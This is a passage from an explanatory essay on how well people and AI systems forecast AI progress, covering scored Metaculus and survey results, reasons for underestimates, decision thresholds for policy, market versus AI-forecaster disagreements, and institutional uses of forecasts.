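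On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that an internal AI system proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved but called the result "not without controversy". NDTV Profit noted that independent mathematicians still had to confirm that the proof answered the exact problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute.

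The stronger case is the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs checked the logic.

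Whether the 5% forecast was on the wrong side depends on the question's wording, which Alexander doesn't give. If it asked for a correct proof found with substantial help from AI, the answer is Yes. If the AI had to work alone, the Riemann proof probably doesn't count, so the answer would depend on OpenAI's proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann proof and Claude supplied key steps. If the question required Clay to award the prize, the answer is certainly No for 2026, because Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted.

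Other forecasts differ in the same way. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2040. The Riemann proof seems to meet that description 14 years early. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, its median date was still December 2035, though only 17 people had forecast. This question may stay open for some time even if both proofs are right.

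Lists of missed forecasts also leave out low forecasts for events that didn't happen. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and no AI solved one by then.

### Scored forecasts on Metaculus and in a 2025 survey

A fairer test scores every question in a set chosen in advance. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website covers the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards faster or slower progress. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of AI research papers.

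They weren't very accurate either. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions across the whole site, on a scale where treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. Scores were no higher on questions with more forecasters and no lower on questions with longer horizons. According to the analysis, some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. For example, one set was about the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT appeared or soon afterwards.

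Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a newer survey, in which 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, forecast AI progress in 2025. The starting values in the table include OpenAI's o3 model where the survey had results for it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human standard) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
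| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

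These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 participants had. They were forecasting over a shorter period, but they also started with a very different view of AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The underestimates in the 2022 tournament may therefore be due as much to who took part as to how hard AI is to forecast. Sempere makes a similar point about his own group of forecasters, which has been more bullish on AI than the superforecasters the institute chose.

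Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later (p = 0.39). The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. Before o3 came out, the median forecast was about 30% too low, and afterwards it was about 10% too high.

The worst forecasting errors were on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, and public concern about technology was less than a third of the level forecast. This may be because forecasters had less good data on such effects than on test scores.

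The survey questions closest to being about incidents asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It removed a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for these forecasts is a poor 0.26, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

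The weapons question also shows why the resolution source matters. Forecasters underestimated the danger when judged by OpenAI's ratings, but overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. These results are compatible because a company can raise its rating before anyone shows that beginners succeed more often with AI in practice.

Some other forecasts were overestimates, and some were accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades an older survey in which AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It concludes that their median dates were "just right" on the whole, but concedes that judging when AI first reached a milestone is subjective.

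Policy is the largest gap in the record. None of these sources scores a set of forecasts about AI laws, treaties or court cases. FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen, Kalshi and Polymarket don't seem to have published separate scores for their AI questions. The best evidence about how well anyone forecasts AI policy is still the record on ordinary politics.

### Why forecasters underestimated AI

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for present circumstances. In most subjects, people who forecast from big ideas do badly. Alexander suggests that starting from a base rate may fail in AI, and that it could be better to reason from a big idea, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Sempere adds that today's forecasters may have adapted to a long period of comparatively slow technological change.

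Benchmarks show how a steep trend can defeat a cautious adjustment. Suppose an AI system solves 10% of a set of problems, and the odds that it solves a typical problem triple every year. Its yearly scores will be

$$10\%,\quad 25\%,\quad 50\%,\quad 75\%,\quad 90\%$$

A forecaster who expects the score to rise by as many points as it did last time will predict 40% after a rise from 10% to 25%, which is too low, and 100% after a rise from 50% to 75%, which is too high. This could explain why the 2025 forecasters underestimated Cybench, which started at 35%, and overestimated SWE-bench Verified, which started at 72%. If so, a forecaster could do better just by extending the trend on a suitable scale.

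Another possibility is that forecasters made one mistake and critics counted it many times. If AI advances faster than expected, it will probably beat the forecasts in maths, coding and reading all at once. Suppose the errors on *n* questions each have variance *σ*² and any two of them have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent errors it would be *σ*²/*n*, so the correlated questions carry as much information as

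$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is

$$\frac{40}{1+39\times0.3}\approx 3.1$$

or about three. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

Correlation between questions makes a long list of misses much weaker evidence of bias. Suppose AI beats the median forecast on 30 of the 40 questions. If the questions were independent, an unbiased forecaster would do at least that badly only about once in 900 times. With a correlation of 0.3, it would happen roughly one time in five.

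The same applies to the four AI results in the 2022 tournament. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts', which favours the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But if the results were so closely linked that the olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%, and the ratio would be less than 4 to 1. The evidence still favours the experts, but perhaps not by much more than a single question would.

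When forecasts made at the same time are correlated, a single surprise can make many of them wrong, but this is a weaker explanation for new misses in later years. The people who forecast in 2022 couldn't have known that progress would speed up. LEAP's panelists in late 2025 and the forecasters of summer 2026 did know, and could have raised their forecasts enough to be too high about as often as too low. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. If each year had been a fair coin toss, the chance of five underestimates in a row would be about 3%. A single surprise could still explain several years of misses if forecasters took time to recognise it, but bad luck becomes a less convincing explanation with each new miss.

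The choice of questions exaggerates the pattern, though. Benchmark questions alone show mostly underestimates, whereas questions about computing power, research papers and public concern suggest the opposite. Critics also tend to collect famous failures, which favors underestimates because a milestone that AI reaches early becomes famous at once, while a mistaken forecast that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 can't be counted as a failure until 2031.

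On this evidence, forecasters probably tend to underestimate how fast AI will improve on well-defined tests, especially when scores are still low. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that they underestimate everything about AI, and it doesn't provide a reliable figure for correcting new forecasts.

### What capability errors mean for policy forecasts

An official might conclude that forecasters who are wrong about AI capabilities will be wrong about AI policy as well. That depends on how much the policy depends on capabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to very fast AI progress over the next few years. It puts the chance of a US-China treaty at 8% if progress is very fast and 0.5% if it isn't. Its overall forecast is

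$$0.1\times8\%+0.9\times0.5\%=1.25\%$$

If the chance of very fast progress is 40%, the forecast should be 3.5%, nearly three times as high. FutureSearch's 1% and Preseen's 2.2% for the treaty could be too low for the same reason. They could also be too high, since very fast progress might make each country more determined to win.

The same mistake hardly matters for other policy questions, such as whether a federal court will strike down a state AI law by June 2028. If a forecaster puts the chance at 20% with very fast progress and 18% without it, correcting the probability of fast progress from 10% to 40% raises the overall forecast only from 18.2% to 18.8%. The outcome depends much more on precedents, judges and court schedules, for which base rates work reasonably well.

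The official can therefore ask for two forecasts, one assuming very fast AI progress and one assuming slower progress. If they are close, a poor record on capabilities is little reason to distrust the answer. If they are far apart, she can combine them using her own estimate of how fast AI will advance. AI forecasters' weakness on conditional questions limits this approach. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute also told Alexander that telling an AI forecaster to pretend it believes in fast progress doesn't work, because it just gives higher numbers for every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

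She should also be careful about assuming that governments will respond as quickly as the technology advances. The people who forecast 2025 underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, yet expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. That is one question in one year, and concern may rise later. But correcting only for the underestimate of AI's growth would probably have made the forecast of public concern worse.

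## Using forecasts in policy decisions

An official who has a forecast still has to decide how to act on it. A 3% chance of a disaster may justify an expensive precaution or none at all, depending on how bad the disaster would be and how much the precaution would help.

### When a probability justifies acting

Suppose a measure costs *c*, the event it guards against would cause a loss *L*, and the measure would prevent a share *s* of that loss. If the event has probability *p*, the measure saves *psL* on average, so it is worth taking when

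$$p > \frac{c}{sL}$$

For example, suppose an attack by AI agents on hospital computers would do $1 billion of damage, and a $20 million security programme would halve it. In millions of dollars, the threshold is

$$\frac{20}{0.5\times 1{,}000}=4\%$$

Suppose an official is deciding whether to fund a programme that costs between $15 million and $30 million and would save $500 million if a particular attack happened. If she uses a prediction market's 3% estimate of the chance of an attack, the expected saving is $15 million and she should turn the programme down. With an AI forecaster's 6% estimate, the expected saving is $30 million and she should fund it.

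She can also use the rule to see how accurate a forecast has to be. Suppose preparing for negotiations on the US-China treaty costs $1 million and would be worth $200 million if the treaty came about. The threshold is then 0.5%, and the forecasts of 1% and 2.2% are both above it, so preparing is worthwhile under either. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for the treaty needs to estimate how much the money would raise the treaty's probability. If $50 million would raise it by half a percentage point, the treaty has to be worth at least $10 billion to justify the spending.

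The share of the loss that a policy would prevent is often harder to estimate than the probability of the loss. It is a causal forecast, so nobody can score it. If the hospital programme prevented only 20% of the damage, the threshold would be 10%, and the official should turn it down whichever forecast she believed. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Sempere also points out that protection against biological weapons may lead an attacker to choose something else. If that halved the hospital programme's benefit, the threshold would double to 8%.

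For the worst catastrophes, the threshold is so low that the rule is little help. With a loss of $1 trillion, the same $20 million measure would be worth taking at any probability above 0.004%, and no forecaster has a record that can be checked at probabilities that low. Many measures would pass, and the official couldn't afford them all. She can still rank measures against the same catastrophe by the share of the loss each prevents per dollar. The probability is the same for all of them, so people who put it at 17% and at 0.25% could agree on the ranking.

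### When a market and an AI forecaster disagree

The official with forecasts of 3% and 6% should first check that both are for the same event. The market may pay out only if the hospitals publicly blame an AI agent for an attack, while she asked the AI forecaster about any attack by an AI agent, disclosed or not. If half of these attacks would stay secret, the two forecasts are consistent, and she should use the 6% because secret attacks do damage too.

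The horizons may differ too. An event with a 3% chance each year has a chance over two years of

$$1-0.97^2\approx 5.9\%$$

so a one-year contract at 3 cents and a two-year forecast of 6% are almost exactly consistent. She should use the horizon over which the programme would protect the hospitals.

If the wording and time horizon match, she should look at the market's liquidity. A trader who believed the AI forecaster's 6% could buy contracts at 3 cents and double their money on average. If sellers are offering $100,000 worth below 6 cents and nobody is buying, the traders watching that market probably don't believe the 6%. If sellers are offering only $200 worth, hardly anyone would bother to correct the price. The cost of waiting for a payout probably doesn't explain the gap, because it tends to keep the prices of improbable events too high, and this price is below the forecast.

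The market's and the AI forecaster's records on similar questions matter more than their overall records, but neither seems to have a published record on AI incidents. Forecasters have erred in both directions about AI, so their past errors don't show whether to raise or lower a forecast of real attacks. A policymaker should also find out whether the AI forecaster saw the market price. If it did and still forecast 6%, its reasoning may contain evidence that traders have missed, or a mistake.

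If none of this explains the gap, she can average the two numbers. The average exceeds 4% if she gives the AI forecaster more than a third of the weight. With equal weights it is 4.5%, and funding the programme gains $2.5 million on average. Finding out which source was right before deciding would be worth another $2.5 million, because half the time it would stop her from funding a programme that loses $5 million on average. That would pay for plenty of research, but it wouldn't justify a long delay if the attack could happen in the meantime.

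### Commitments tied to a forecast

Governments and charities can also decide in advance what they will do if a forecast probability rises. Sempere compares this to aid agencies that start preparing when a weather forecast predicts a flood. He gives the example of a $100 million fund against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The funder pays after an attack causes over $1 billion in damage, or earlier if a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. He argues that such promises let funders prepare for threats they don't believe in, because they expect never to pay.

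How much they should expect to pay depends on the trigger. If a forecast is right on average and now stands at *p*, the chance that it will ever reach a higher probability *q* is at most *p*/*q*. A forecast that starts at 1% will reach 5% at most one time in five, because if it did so more often, the attack would have to happen more than 1% of the time. A funder who releases the whole $100 million at 5% should expect to spend at most $20 million. One who releases $10 million at 5%, $40 million at 50% and the rest at 75% should expect to spend at most about $3.5 million.

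The later payments may come too late, because an AI agent could carry out an attack before any forecast passed 50%. But the early trigger will mostly produce false alarms, since the event follows a well-calibrated 5% forecast only one time in twenty, and the funder has to be willing to spend the money anyway. The decision rule should determine the trigger level. If the $100 million would halve the damage, releasing it at 5% makes sense only when an attack would be expected to cause at least $4 billion in damage.

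Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, would object to a fully automatic trigger. In Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting*, she says she wants predictions to take her "up to the point of decision" but wants a human to remain responsible for the decision. A funder could compromise by automating cheap, reversible steps, such as putting an emergency team on call, and requiring a vote before releasing the rest of the money.

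Anyone who stands to receive the money has a reason to push the forecast above the trigger. They could manipulate the price in a thinly traded market, but AI forecasters can also be exploited. Suppose repeated runs of a system average 3% and typically vary by 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 runs will be nearly 6%, so an applicant allowed to choose which run to submit could easily pass a 5% trigger. Applicants could also publish alarming articles for the system to find, or press for a broader definition of an attack. The funder can make this harder by fixing the question, the system and the number of runs in advance, and by requiring the median to stay above the trigger for a month. However, waiting a month makes the money less useful in a fast-moving crisis.

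A forecast that prompts action can make itself false. Suppose a funder will release money if the forecast risk of an attack is 5% or higher, and the money would cut the risk from 8% to 4%. A forecast of 5% or higher would then lower the risk to 4%, and a lower forecast would leave it at 8%, so no forecast of the actual risk can be correct.

A gradual release avoids this. Suppose the funder releases money in proportion to the forecast *f*, up to the full amount at 10%, and the protection is proportional to the money. A correct forecast then has to satisfy

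$$f=0.08\left(1-0.5\times\frac{f}{0.10}\right)$$

which gives 5.7%. The funder releases 57% of the money, and the risk really is 5.7%. Alternatively, the funder could ask an AI forecaster for the risk if no money were released, although nobody could score the answer once the money had gone out.

Successful warnings also damage a forecaster's record. If one adviser gives an attack an 80% chance, another gives it 10%, and the government prevents it, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.01 (lower is better). Kayyem judges success by the harm avoided, which is the right standard, but applying it requires estimating what would have happened without the warning. Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Diplomats who read that a treaty has a 1% chance of succeeding may put less effort into it, which would help keep its chances low.

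### Who has used forecasts

The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected forecasts from analysts, specialists and members of the public to inform research and US government policy. The programme began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and moved to RAND, a policy research organisation, in 2024. RAND reports 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions over seven seasons. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requests for forecasts came from RAND's researchers and the policymakers they supported, and staff broke each broad request into questions that the forecasters could answer.

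RAND's (2024) review of the programme's year describes several of these requests. Researchers studying US export controls asked about China's ability to make advanced lithography tools, which print circuits onto chips. They set out to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's own analysts. A team working on Russian disinformation asked about the 2025 German elections. An unnamed US government client received forecasts on subjects including the South China Sea, the conflict in Syria and Chinese AI.

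RAND describes the benefits as insight for researchers and awareness among decision makers. A fellow on the lithography project said the results would "help inform proposed policy actions", but the review doesn't name a decision that changed. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) similarly calls the forecasts a unique source of information for US government stakeholders. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still aimed to make the programme the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND has since closed it, and the archive page gives no reason. The closure is only weak evidence that officials didn't value the forecasts, because useful programmes also lose their funding.

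The British government has run a forecasting tournament called Cosmic Bazaar. In its first year, civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, how far Arctic sea ice would retreat and how far COVID-19 infections would fall, according to an Economist article copied in the forum post *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*. The forecasters worked for the government that would use their forecasts. The article doesn't report any policy that changed as a result.

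Hürriyet Daily News reported in October 2026 that the British startup Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. The newspaper doesn't say what the government asked or what it did with the answers. Mantic, which sells forecasts, claims in a guest post for Thinking Machines that automated forecasting could significantly improve decisions in government. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, another seller, predicts that by 2030 today's decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking".

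In July 2026 the British government released five scenarios for AI in 2030 as a shared baseline for departments. It gave them no probabilities and warned that "they are not predictions" (quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Scenarios are enough to judge a policy that works well in all five or badly in all five. The hospital programme, however, would gain $480 million in a scenario with an attack and lose $20 million in the others, so departments would still need to know whether the attack scenario had more than a 4% chance.

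Sempere says that Sentinel, the organisation he runs, searches millions of news items each week for signs of large-scale catastrophes, estimates the probabilities of the top risks, and takes on specific requests. He gives no example of a decision that the estimates changed. He says forecasters are much more motivated when they know a question will feed into an important decision, and he asks decision makers to announce this beforehand.

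Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Google DeepMind also had human superforecasters predict the risks from one of its models. He cites this as an example of how rarely institutions consult forecasters, and doesn't report what the company did with the forecasts.

### The dispute over impact

Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writes in Asterisk that the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". The intended users of its conditional questions about policies didn't adopt them either. Schwarz does give one example of a forecast changing a decision. He learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. He now sells a competing product, but he has little reason to understate what his own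 work at Metaculus achieved.

In *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked trader on Manifold estimates that effective altruists, who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. Other causes they fund have produced results, such as lives saved by malaria prevention, hens moved out of cages and laws on AI. The trader argues that forecasting has produced nothing comparable because its supporters started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. The trader also argues that if forecasts were really useful, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or subsidised markets on important questions, but most has gone to platforms and software. The trader suspects that forecasting survives because it is a fun game that feels productive.

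Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replies in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies (rules for which safeguards they need as models become more capable), advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at British and American agencies. Most of the details are confidential. He also lists presentations to government bodies, including the Congressional Budget Office, and citations in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers.

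Rosenberg's best public example is a grant programme. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and the institute found that progress on them did little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. These results partly inspired the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to invite proposals for better benchmarks. The funder's announcement cites the tournament, and Rosenberg says the funder told the institute that the tournament had played a role. The forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but their prediction that existing tests would soon be too easy was accurate enough for this decision.

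The other examples are harder to judge. A citation shows that somebody read a forecast, but a forecast changes a decision only if it moves the decision-maker's estimate across their threshold for acting. An official who will act at 4% will do the same thing whether the forecast is 1% or 2%. The confidential work may have had large effects, and secrecy is normal when advising companies and security agencies, but outsiders can't tell whether the effects were good. One commenter argued that consulting superforecasters could have made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. Rosenberg replied that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts have largely agreed so far.

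He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and organisations that publish data, such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly. He concedes that his field has fallen far short of his hopes. He has been "underwhelmed" by how well experts and superforecasters predict AI progress, and he thinks the problem of fitting conditional forecasts to decision makers' needs is still unsolved. In his favour, the institute was only a little over three years old. He also expects AI forecasters to cut the cost of good forecasts by a factor of more than a hundred and to let officials include confidential documents as inputs.

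Another commenter, who works on a platform for forecasting social science results, suggested estimating the total value of forecasts. She could think of interested organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year. If both percentages were 0.1%, they would be worth $100,000 a year. The sceptical trader doubted that people can estimate such small percentages. She replied that an organisation could track which parts of its spending used forecasts, which would measure the first percentage but not the second.

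Judging how a forecast affected a decision requires a record of what officials would have done without it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a formal way for policymakers to request forecasts and a review of how the forecasts affected decisions and outcomes. In the simplest version, an official would write down her intended decision and the threshold at which a forecast would change it before she sees the forecast. If the programmes at RAND and in the British government had published such notes, even years later, there would be much less dispute about whether their forecasts influenced policy.

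Forecasts may also have little effect if policymakers had no part in making them. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* warns that forecasting teams inside the State Department could have this problem. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a column published in Arabic, Harford writes that much of the value of forecasting comes from bringing experts and decision makers together to think about the unexpected, and that someone who only presses a button for an AI forecast misses this. An AI forecaster would be cheaper than Cosmic Bazaar, but it wouldn't give hundreds of civil servants practice in questioning their assumptions.

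### Forecasts as advocacy

Some people want a forecast to help them win an argument. Sempere warns that forecasts can become propaganda if the organisers write leading questions, choose forecasters who already agree with them, and ask for probabilities without penalising forecasters who are wrong.

The choice of forecasters can determine the result by itself. In the conditional trees study, experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 17% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Suppose a funder will act if the average estimate of a 20-person panel exceeds 4%, and each panelist gives their group's average estimate. The panel's average is 3.6% with four experts and 16 superforecasters, and 4.4% with five experts and 15 superforecasters, so replacing one superforecaster with an expert changes the funder's decision. If the funder used the median instead, whichever group had a majority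 would determine the result.

Advocates can also make the same risk look larger or smaller by choosing the time period they report. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, its chance over 20 years is 33%. A group campaigning for a new law could truthfully cite the 33%, while a company opposing it could truthfully cite the 2%. Officials should ask both for the probability over the period their decision covers.

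AI forecasters could make this problem worse because they seem neutral. Alexander expects people to accept an 11% forecast more readily from an AI than from a human, and thinks machines may partly escape accusations of bias. But a person still writes the question and decides whether to publish the answer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that AI systems can explain their reasoning, which helps persuade decision makers. Harford cautions that language models, like experts, are good at producing justifications that look logical on the surface. He is also uneasy about large companies controlling the systems. Those companies have a direct interest in forecasts about AI regulation.

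Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will change policy much in either direction. Governments already adopt policies that almost no expert supports, and he sees no strong reason why adding an AI expert would matter. He is more hopeful about the long run, if people gradually learn to rely on AI forecasts after years of good predictions. Greater reliance would also increase the temptation to misuse the forecasts.

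Organisers can make their forecasts more credible by publishing the questions before anyone answers them, letting opponents write half of them, and reporting every result. An official who receives a single striking number from a campaign should ask what other questions the campaign commissioned. She can also put the question to a different AI forecaster in her own words for a few dollars.
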